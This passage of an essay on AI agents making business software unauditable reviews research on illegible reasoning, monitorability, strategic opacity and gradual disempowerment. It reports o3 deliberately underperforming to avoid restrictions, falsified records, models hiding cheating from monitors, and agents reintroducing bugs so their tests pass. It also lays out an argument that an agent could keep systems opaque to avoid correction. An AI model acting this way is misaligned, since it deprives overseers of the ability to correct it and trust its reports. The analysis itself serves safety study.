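The side-effect explanation requires the fewest assumptions. The sales director wants correct discounts and the agent delivers them, but the auditor who will need the reasons in two years does not help write the request. Sometimes people choose this outcome, as OpenAI's engineers did when they accepted code that suited Codex better than human readers. But what suits agents can also suit people. Lopopolo reports that the team favoured technologies often described as "boring" because they are easier for agents to model, and most engineers know those technologies too.

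Asking agents for readable code has had mixed results. In *SlopCodeBench*, giving GPT 5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid more than halved its erosion score. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reran ten techniques for improving AI-written code and found that instructions about quality, given in a single request, increased the number of maintainability problems on every model. Generating four or more versions and keeping the one that a ranking program scored highest usually did at least as well as more elaborate techniques that used the same amount of computing. To use this method, someone at the wholesaler would have to decide that readable code is worth several times the computing cost.

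### Systems that change their own inputs

An agent that edits a codebase changes the code it will later have to read. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of feedback in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, before coding agents existed. Their main example was a news service scored on how well it predicts what its readers will click. The service can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict.

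They called an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the score, and "revealed" if the learning process would discover that behaviour given enough training. Otherwise the incentive stays hidden, and the system acts as if it did not exist. To find out when hidden incentives come to light, they used a small game in which a learner's reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

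| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Because the researchers set the learners to count only the current reward, the learners should always have defected. Cooperating means giving up immediate reward to improve one's own future situation, which was the behaviour that was supposed to stay hidden.

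Basic learning algorithms passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. In large populations, many learners then cooperated. Nobody had told them to consider the future, but the copying favoured learners whose earlier choices had put them in a good position. In a simulated news service, the same technique made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further.

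The researchers tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This worked well in the small games but not in the news simulation.

A company could create similar conditions by running several versions of an agent on separate codebases and copying whichever did best after six months. A version that left behind code only it could handle would then have an advantage. That advantage looks small at present, because three of the four models that Patel and colleagues tested did worse on agents' code than on people's. This would become a serious concern if agents began to do better on their own code while people did worse. Rotating different agents and human programmers through each codebase might help, though the failure in the news simulation is a reason not to rely on it.

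### Correct answers that people cannot check

Selection can also make work harder to read when a system has no influence over its later inputs. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model got more answers right, but its written solutions became longer and solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

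Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They were reliable on solutions from before the training, but slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the training. The decline was greatest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

The reward did not depend on how clear the text was, so the text could become confusing without lowering the reward. If an agent's training rewards only passing tests, the names, comments and structure of its code can change in the same way. Even a slight advantage can then make an opaque habit common. Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's solutions skips the explanation, and in each round of training those solutions are 5 percent more likely to be copied than the rest. The odds of skipping it grow by a factor of 1.05 per round, so after about 94 rounds half of the solutions will skip it.

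As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a large model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and also had it produce convincing wrong ones so that the verifier would learn to catch them. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the correct solutions, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. The large model reached 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for one rewarded for correctness alone, a gap known as the legibility tax.

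Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided almost all of this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that is easy to check. The solver got 57.0 percent of problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 percent. A single model trained to do both got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also counted a translation as faithful if it reached the same final answer, even by a different route. That isn't enough for an auditor, because an explanation can reach the right result and still give a false reason, as the wholesaler's refund letter did.

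### Whether training makes reasoning less readable

Most of the later research concerns chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Developers read this text to monitor their agents, but training often rewards only the answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that several, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to produce reasoning that was harder to read, and harder questions also made the reasoning less legible.

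More capable models tend to write reasoning that is less useful to weaker models, but there are exceptions. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the opening parts of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, to see whether these helped them reach the right answer. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning was only −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh out of twelve for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first.

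Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence than comparisons between finished models, which cannot show that training caused the difference. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded a model for shorter reasoning, which saves money. On a set of difficult science questions, an AI judge's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. One run included a routine penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour, and the model's stated reasoning stopped matching what it did. In the run without the penalty, the reasoning matched. Two runs are little evidence, but they suggest that a setting chosen for other purposes can affect how well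 people can monitor a model.

Researchers disagree about whether words in models' reasoning drift from their ordinary meanings if developers do nothing to prevent it. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, one side argued that this happens by default when training rewards only results. The other side replied that the cause was probably a flaw in a particular training process, because OpenAI's models produced by far the strangest reasoning, while other companies' capable models write fairly plain English.

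The first side answered that other companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers some support for this. It reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, and that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude's clear reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what happens without such pressure. But one member of the first side also weakened its case by reporting that the most extreme repetition in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 came from later safety training. Training for results can clearly make reasoning harder to read, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

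It is even less clear that the same thing happens to code. The models with garbled reasoning still gave coherent answers, and a pull request is more like an answer than a chain of thought. Kadam also found that, across thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. So far, selection does not seem to be making agents' code less readable overall, although these measurements would not detect when the reason for a piece of code has been lost, as with the promise to the hospitals.

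### Rewarding what people can read

If selection is the cause, the remedy is to change what training rewards. Anwar and colleagues restored some of the lost readability by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict. Apart from an adjustment for length, the reward for an answer o to a question x after reasoning z is

r = log [ p(o | x, z) / average of p(o | x, z′) ]

where the average covers all the chains of thought z′ that the model sampled for the same question. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the ratio is 4 and the reward is positive. Vague reasoning that would fit any answer gives a ratio of 1 and earns nothing. On the science questions, this recovered 56 percent of the lost readability and kept 80 percent of the savings in length.

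The method also helped with a model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming tests from a monitor. The extra training raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4 percent to 37.4 percent, with few additional false alarms, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

For code, developers could use reward models like those in *Themis* (2026), which score readability and maintainability as well as correctness. Suitable training examples are scarce for qualities other than correctness, which may be one reason developers have neglected those qualities. Kadam's review of 628 studies warns that agents learn to game any single automatic score. Some agents produced fixes that satisfied the checker but not human reviewers, and others learned to write trivial code. Developers would therefore need to test regularly whether people can still understand and change the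 code.

### The argument for strategic opacity

An agent might also make a system opaque on purpose. The argument does not depend on what the agent wants, but it has five premises:

1. The agent has an aim that its operators do not share, and the aim persists from task to task.
2. To achieve it, the agent must keep operating or keep certain results in place.
3. People who understood the system would probably stop the agent or undo those results.
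4. If the system is hard to understand, they are less likely to do so in time.
5. The agent can foresee this, and can create or preserve the opacity at a cost lower than the benefit.

Such an agent has a reason to keep the system opaque. This is an application of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 argument that some means, such as self-preservation, are useful for so many goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this combines two claims, since a means can be useful for most goals even if most agents never pursue it.

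Premises 2 and 3 are easy to defend for an agent that satisfies premise 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. It concedes that this argument establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown but not how strong that incentive is, so we can't use it to predict what an agent will do.

Other philosophers doubt that the incentive is strong or general. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they are biased towards keeping those desires and leaving less to chance, but not guaranteed to do either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can be fully rational about means without trying to preserve its goals. If so, an agent has less reason to hide from retraining,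 though it could still want to protect a result it cares about now. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little unless we know the agent's final goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which software that maintains invoices does not have.

Premises 1 and 5 are the most doubtful for today's agents. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last cannot easily carry out a plan that takes months. But the same model runs in every session, so a tendency it acquired in training could recur each time without memory. Opacity also has disadvantages for the agent. Its later sessions must read the code, and a company that cannot follow an agent's work may replace it. Clear code could persuade the company to give the agent wider permissions, so readable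 work may serve a hidden aim better until the company can no longer do without the agent.

Even if all five premises hold, they don't show that the agent is trying to take power from people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematical results on agents that prefer to keep their options open. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the step from self-preservation to catastrophe needs strong additional premises, and that the experimental evidence is not yet enough to justify that step.

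### What is known about models' hidden aims

No documented case shows an agent restructuring a codebase to avoid an audit, but there is evidence, mostly from artificial tests, for some of what this would require. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined o3 during a stage of training meant only to make it more capable. OpenAI conducted the study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model increasingly reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, including in tests where it was just solving engineering problems. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" also came to refer more often to oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review.

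In one test, the model learned that it would face restrictions if it did too well. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7 percent of runs at the end of this training stage and in 10.8 percent after all its training, apparently at least partly to avoid the restrictions. Of these results, this one is the closest to strategy, because the model acted against its instructions to prevent a correction.

In many of the tests, the model's rate of misbehavior rose during the training stage or stayed about as high as it had been at the start. But the researchers found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious persona. In one test, later safety training reduced the share of runs with falsified records from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model also wrote about oversight less often in its reasoning, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether its reasons had improved or it had only stopped writing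 them down.

Much of this behavior could come from selection in training rather than an independent aim. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a model in training came to favor hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions. Such a model might hide a mistake because hiding mistakes had been rewarded, without any plan for the future. It may also be bad at concealment. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor reading a model's reasoning was very successful at spotting attempts to cheat on software tests. The title of a later OpenAI report, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, describes another reassuring limitation.

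### How to tell the causes apart

Nobody can identify the cause from the finished code alone, but a company or a developer could change the conditions and see whether the code changes:

| Change | If side effect | If selection | If strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for true reasons and pay for the extra work | The reasons appear and hold up | The reasons appear, but the habit returns when nobody asks | Reasons are missing or false where the truth would lead to a correction |
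| Reward readability in training | Little effect if the agent already writes clearly on request | The agent writes readable code without being asked | The code looks better, but important gaps may remain |
| Tell the agent that an audit could lead to its replacement | No effect | No effect, unless training rewarded hiding problems | The system becomes harder to audit |

The last change borrows from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who ran one test in two versions. High scores would block the model's deployment in the first version, and low scores would in the second. Reasoning about the test increased during training only in the first version. The wholesaler could have an agent reorganise copies of the discount table many times. In half the runs, the wholesaler would mention to the agent that the audit might lead to its replacement, and in the other half that the audit concerned only tax. An auditor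 who didn't know which message the agent had received would then try to trace the discounts.

A difference between the two halves would be a warning but would not prove strategy. An agent whose training rewarded it for getting past reviewers might react to the word "audit" out of habit. To separate habit from strategy, researchers could check whether the agent still hides things when doing so earns no reward and makes its task harder. Finding no difference would not rule out strategy either, because an agent that recognises the test might behave well only while it lasts.

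A missing explanation, by contrast, is only weak evidence that the agent is acting strategically. Suppose the company puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, and a strategic agent would be twice as likely as an ordinary one to omit an explanation. An omission then raises the chance only to about 1 in 500. If a clear difference between the two halves of the experiment were 50 times as likely with a strategic agent, it would raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, enough to justify an investigation.

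If the agent is acting strategically, neither paying for explanations nor rewarding readable code is enough, because the agent could write explanations just to satisfy the reader. The wholesaler would have to restrict what the agent can change, keep records it cannot edit, and have people or an unrelated model reconstruct the reasons from original evidence such as contracts. It could start by paying for explanations and checking a sample against the contracts. This is cheap, would fix the problem if it is only a side effect, and would make any remaining gaps easier to notice.

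## From unauditable systems to lost human control

If the wholesaler never finds out why its customers get the discounts they do, it could lose money or even go out of business, and its customers would buy elsewhere. People in general would lose control only if many organisations became unable to correct their systems and nobody outside could step in. The theory of gradual disempowerment explains how that might happen. It is mainly about jobs, taxes and votes, and unreadable code is relevant to only parts of it.

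### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to function. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because a company needs staff, and a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, whoever wins the election.

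This implicit influence weakens if AI does the same work better and more cheaply. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits could neglect its citizens without losing much revenue, and a strike doesn't threaten an employer that can manage without the strikers. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because managers save money by replacing staff and eventually lose business to competitors if they refuse.

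People could try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by passing laws that preserve jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to get harder as the changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, and friendlier laws and attitudes then help them replace more people.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* accepts this model but disputes its assumption that institutions serve people fairly well today. The Horizon scandal supports that objection. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its subpostmasters even though it needed them to run its branches. Public anger, a form of explicit influence, did eventually help them, but about twenty years late. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024, after a television drama about the case.

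Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), starting from measurement instead of labour. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and much less well for what they really want, such as less crime. AI makes trial and error far more powerful. A police force might then reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, until the systems became too complex for anyone to do this without AI. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

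The second half of his scenario involves AI systems that seek influence and behave well until people could no longer recover from their failure. That depends on the kind of strategic behaviour for which there is still little evidence. But even without any scheming, leaders might discover, as in his scenario, that they have formal authority but no actual control over what their institutions do.

### What opacity adds

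Most of this could happen even if every system stayed fully auditable. People could watch each step and still find that any company or country would lose too much by stopping alone. Opacity makes the process harder to notice and reverse.

Suppose the finance director tells the agent to reduce complaints about invoices. Over a year, the agent makes fifty small changes, most of which correct real errors. One of them hides the complaints form behind a login page, and another closes any dispute in which the customer takes more than ten days to reply. Complaints fall by 40 percent. If the system is auditable, someone can look up the changes to the complaints procedure and undo those two. If it isn't, the director sees only the 40 percent drop, which looks like a success.

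She will probably ask the agent for an explanation, and her control then depends on how good its account is. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index for a person who relies on an AI adviser:

Disempowerment at time t = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the start without the adviser. E[V(t)] is the outcome she can expect with it, judged by what she originally wanted. If the director could have scored 70 out of 100 on her own and gets 90 with the adviser, the index is −20, meaning she is better off. But as the adviser's influence grows, the result she could secure without its messages gets worse, even if her goals stay the same. The index doesn't show this loss while the advice is good, because it is −20 whether she could still score 70 alone or only 20.

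The agent may also decide which options the director gets to choose from. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call this agenda control in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They distinguish it from removing people from decisions and from giving AI systems a vote of their own. If the agent draws up a shortlist of two payment providers, the director makes a real choice between them but never sees the providers the agent rejected.

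Delegation can also increase people's power. The director can now change the payment terms for a whole country in an afternoon. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism of the theory, argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people want. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats it as an open question whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it.

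Losing a skill need not matter either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They can still see for themselves whether they have arrived. Similarly, the director is more powerful with the agent as long as she can recognise a bad result and get a different one, but she can do neither with the complaints figures.

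### How one company loses the way back

A company may reorganise its work around an agent to make the agent more reliable. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, points out that the driverless taxi company Waymo started in suburban Phoenix, where the roads form a grid and the weather is predictably sunny. He thinks most routes to reliable AI will involve rebuilding human work in a similar way, and this worries him more than an AI rebellion.

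Suppose the wholesaler earns a profit of €900,000 a year and employs five clerks to bill its customers. Its costs might develop as follows:

| Year | What happens | Condition | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes over routine changes to the software | It is cheaper than a programmer and rarely makes obvious mistakes | €5,000 to restore and check last month's version |
| 2 | The agent replaces the discount rules with its nightly table | Nobody pays for a record of the reasons | €60,000 to reconstruct the rules from contracts and staff interviews |
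| 4 | Most of the clerks and programmers leave and the company doesn't replace them | Managers regard spare skill as waste | €300,000 to hire and train successors, who then rebuild the rules |
| 6 | The company sends 20,000 invoices a month instead of 4,000, at prices based on the agent's low costs | Competitors have done the same, so it cannot raise its prices | Over €1.1 million a year |

The last figure is based on a clerk handling 800 invoices a month. The company would need 25 clerks at €45,000 a year each, a total of €1,125,000 a year. If competition has kept its profit at €900,000, hiring them would result in a loss. The company could have paid for the return with one month's profit in year 2 or four months' profit in year 4.

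The company could go back without billing by hand. It could revive the software from year 1, but that version lacks six years of tax changes, products and promises to customers. It could also pay for another agent to build a clearer system, which may be the best option if enough evidence of the old rules survives.

None of these steps is inevitable. Having all five clerks bill by hand for one day each quarter would cost about €4,000 a year and would keep the condition for year 4 from being fully met. Managers may still cut the practice, because it adds an expense to every budget and may never prove useful. A law requiring all wholesalers to keep the ability to bill by hand would deal with the condition for year 6, since none of them would lose business by obeying it.

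*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar chain in government. Officials come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI. People's abilities then decline until they can no longer contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. The chain is plausible, but its last steps follow only if nobody retrains people, hires skilled staff or keeps some in reserve.

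Companies sometimes rehire after AI-led job cuts. *What You Lose in the Tunnel* (Brown, 2026) cites a survey of 600 personnel managers by the outplacement firm Careerminds, in which a third of the companies that had made such cuts had already rehired for a quarter to half of the roles. These companies could presumably still find people who knew the work, but Brown warns that this option is disappearing.

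### Compilers and suppliers

People already depend on compilers and suppliers whose work they don't understand, and they haven't lost control as a result, so such dependence isn't dangerous in itself.

Compilers make mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which they found by running randomly generated programs through several compilers and comparing the results. This method works because separate teams have built compilers for the same language. Compilers can also be sabotaged. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described one that would add a backdoor to a login program and copy the sabotage into later versions of itself, with no trace in anyone's source code. Programmers can accept these risks because outsiders have ways to discover a wrong translation.

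Some of an agent's work resembles a compiler's in that it can be checked against an independent definition. Tax law defines the correct tax on an invoice, so a second program can check the agent's calculation. The hotel chain's 7 percent discount can't be checked this way once the agent's table is the only record of it. A compiler also leaves the programmer to decide what a program should do, whereas the wholesaler's agent makes many such decisions itself.

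The comparison with suppliers has the same limits. The wholesaler can weigh a delivery of coffee and buy from someone else if it is short. It can also switch to another developer's agent if the first becomes expensive or unreliable. But the new agent will inherit the same unexplained table, and the clerks who could have explained it will still be gone.

### Old government software

Governments were running programs that few people understood long before AI agents existed. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten critical old systems. They were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. Several used outdated languages such as COBOL, which fewer and fewer programmers know. Three of the ten agencies had no documented plan for modernising their system.

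The US Internal Revenue Service keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in a program from the 1960s called the Individual Master File. It had been trying to replace the program since about 2000. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had paused two projects essential to the replacement and no longer had a completion date. This resembles the wholesaler's position in year 4 or later, except that a government can afford to run an expensive system for decades.

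It is much less clear that anyone lost control. Congress has kept changing tax law, and in 2020 the same tax authority sent the first pandemic relief payments about two weeks after Congress approved them. Old code made changes slow and expensive, but elected politicians still decided which ones to make.

That spring, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL as hundreds of thousands of people applied for unemployment benefits. The economist Michael Navarrete later estimated in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* that delays in states with antiquated systems reduced spending enough to cost the US economy at least $40 billion. However, the historian Mar Hicks argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that New Jersey's COBOL had kept working and the newer website in front of it had failed, which would mean the state's leaders didn't know which part of their system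 was broken.

People can recover their understanding of old code when they have a reason to. Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Programmers went through decades of poorly documented software to correct this, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost the country about $100 billion. They had a fixed deadline and a fault that everyone could describe in one sentence, but an organisation whose agents have slowly changed its priorities would have neither.

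Better AI may make such recoveries much easier. An agent could explain sixty-year-old code to people who never learned the language, or translate it into another language, as agents did with Bun. This is a strong objection to the idea that tangled software can never be untangled. But no agent can deduce from the code what the sales director promised the hotel over the phone.

Even then, the company could make a new decision. It could write to every customer whose discount it can't explain, offer new terms and record the reasons this time. Some customers would be angry and a few might sue. But a company can replace old decisions even when the reasons for them are lost, as long as its managers still have the authority to make new ones and can tell whether the agent has carried them out.

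### Mortgage securities before 2008

Structured finance shows what can happen when many institutions depend on the same opaque products. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold bonds backed by the repayments. Other firms pooled the riskier bonds into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), then pooled pieces of those into further CDOs. If a CDO holds pieces of 100 others, each of those holds 100 mortgage bonds, and each bond has a 200-page prospectus, a careful investor would have to read two million pages.

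Most investors relied on credit ratings instead of studying the underlying loans. In 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, reported that the rating agency Moody's gave its highest rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly that year. A few investors did study the loans and made fortunes by betting against the securities. The information was available, but investors who trusted the ratings saw no point in reading it.

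When house prices fell, banks could not tell which other banks were about to fail, so they stopped lending to one another. The government committed more than $180 billion to the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed many of the securities. By the commission's count, American households lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth, and about four million families had lost their homes by the time it reported. Reckless lending and borrowing caused much of this damage, so opacity accounts for only part of it.

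People could understand these financial holdings again once someone paid for the work of examining them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York took over many of the securities that AIG had owned or insured, hired specialists to manage them, and by 2012 had sold them for over $9 billion more than it had lent against them. In 2014 regulators began to require data on individual loans for many publicly sold mortgage securities. The collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers took longer to sort out, and the liquidation of its US brokerage ended only in 2022.

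Both precedents support the objection that failures prompt correction, but the corrections depended on circumstances that might not last. Retired programmers still knew COBOL, and specialists could still value a mortgage bond. Governments also had strong reasons to act, because unemployed citizens pay less tax and vote against incumbents. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, advanced AI would weaken the tax incentive. After agents had done the work for twenty years, there might also be no specialists left.

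### From many organisations to a whole society

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either. The wholesaler in year 6 has lost its own means of restoring control, but other companies, courts and governments haven't lost theirs.

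The damage would spread further if organisations failed for the same reason. Suppose a country has 20 essential organisations, such as its tax office and largest banks, and each has a 10 percent chance of becoming unable to manage without its agents. If these risks were independent, the chance of this happening to all 20 would be practically zero. If one shared cause decided the outcome for all of them, the chance would be 10 percent. The real chance would lie in between, but shared pressures raise it, because a few companies make most of the leading models and competition pushes every organisation to rely on agents. In the 2008 financial crisis, the shared cause was a belief that US house prices would not fall nationwide.

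Somebody would also have to prevent people from rebuilding what they had lost. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared large-scale delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. He argued that the AI systems would eventually be far more powerful than people and could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. This assumes that the AI systems would want to. But Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that people whose income depends on AI might also resist. He adds that early choices can be hard to undo even when they are not the best, because everyone has adapted to them, as with the width of railway tracks.

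Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment describes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the opposition disempowerment would provoke. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. The people AI displaces now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries will also differ, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control of technology. Jedlička therefore expects many paths instead of one global decline.

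He is right that the theory needs an account of conflict. But the screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of influence to disappear. Opposition also needs a target, and a union can fight a plan to dismiss 500 clerks much more easily than 500 small changes to a claims procedure that nobody can reconstruct. Christiano thought that any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. But it would still have people who knew how to run things without AI, which would make a permanent worldwide loss of control less likely.

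*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that all humans could lose power unless AI is misaligned. It argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI assistants to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. It guesses that humans all losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than a small group gaining extreme power over everyone else or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. By contrast, Zvi's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment.

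Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An agent that does what its user asks and never lies can still leave out reasons that nobody asked for. A truthful assistant can also repeat errors in the records it reads. If the finance director asked one about the hotel's refund, it would repeat the false story about a late delivery. Leaders with honest assistants could be misinformed in the same way about far more important matters, although they would probably notice sooner if they had independent evidence to check the answers against.

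Concentration of power in a small group would be little comfort to everyone outside it. *human empowerment in an ai society* distinguishes such concentration from a bad equilibrium that no participant wanted, such as an arms race. Unauditable systems could contribute to both. A company would have great power over thousands of customers if its agents maintained the only usable account of how those customers' systems worked. The company itself might also be unable to explain the systems.

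*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem leaves people time to respond, with AI's help and a better understanding than they have today. This is persuasive for visible problems such as unemployment, but much less so for changes no one can see. Christiano warned that people who fix every small failure promptly may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them. Still, the weakest step in the argument for concern is the one from individual systems that humans can't audit to a lasting loss of control across society. That step requires shared dependence, the disappearance of outside expertise, and governments unwilling or unable to intervene, all before anyone builds AI that can reliably untangle the systems.

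### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Researchers have begun to look for early signs. Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for the potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example when someone sent a partner messages written by Claude without changing them. The most common severe form, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why.

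These were mostly problems in people's private lives, so they show little about organisations. However, users rated the worrying conversations higher than average. Managers may react similarly to their agents' work, in which case their satisfaction would be a poor guide to whether something is wrong.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of how much AI does in the economy, culture and government. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that adoption figures cannot show whether AI use gives people power or takes it away. For example, everyone at a company might use AI to write all of their code and still be in charge. The post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do, or testing whether supervisors approve cases sent to them that they should reject.

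Moon and Boudreaux's proposal comes closer to what an auditor would want. They define a coalition as a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and call it minimal if it needs every member. For a large refund at the wholesaler, the only minimal coalition was once a clerk and a manager. It became an agent and the manager when the agent took over the clerk's job, and then the agent alone when the agent split the refund into three. Moon and Boudreaux would track how many minimal coalitions exist, how large they are and how many of their members are human. In the extreme case of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

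The method could reveal a loss of control that adoption figures don't show, if someone records who actually decides. A manager who approves every refund without reading it would still count as a member of the coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and what expertise and institutional knowledge this would take. The wholesaler could estimate every year how many months of profit it would cost to return to human decision-making. In the example, the estimate rises from less than one month in year 2 to four months in year 4, while the company can still afford to act on it.

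## Ways to check a system without reading all of it

The wholesaler's auditor has two weeks, too little time to read everything the agent has written. She can still run the software on chosen cases, ask for a proof that it obeys certain rules, or have other AI models look for mistakes. She can also rely on limits that the company set before the agent started work. Each method requires her to trust something smaller than the whole codebase, such as the choice of test cases or the wording of a rule, and the check fails if that thing is wrong.

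### Tests and their authors

A passing test shows that the software gave the expected result for one input. What can be concluded about other inputs depends on how the tested ones were chosen. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of last month's 4,000 invoices at random, works out each total from the contracts and finds no mistakes. If 40 of the 4,000 were wrong, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time, so she can be fairly sure that fewer than 40 are wrong. To rule out even four wrong invoices with similar confidence, she would have to check about 2,100. She still wouldn't know how the software handles situations that didn't arise last month, such as a change in the tax rate.

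Checking random samples takes work, so companies rely mostly on test suites, and agents now write many of the tests themselves. Suppose the sales director promised Irish customers 30 days from delivery to pay, but the agent writes code that counts the 30 days from the invoice date. It then writes a test that checks whether an invoice dated 1 March is due on 31 March, and the test passes. If a programmer later corrects the code, the test fails, and an agent told to make every test pass may put the mistake back.

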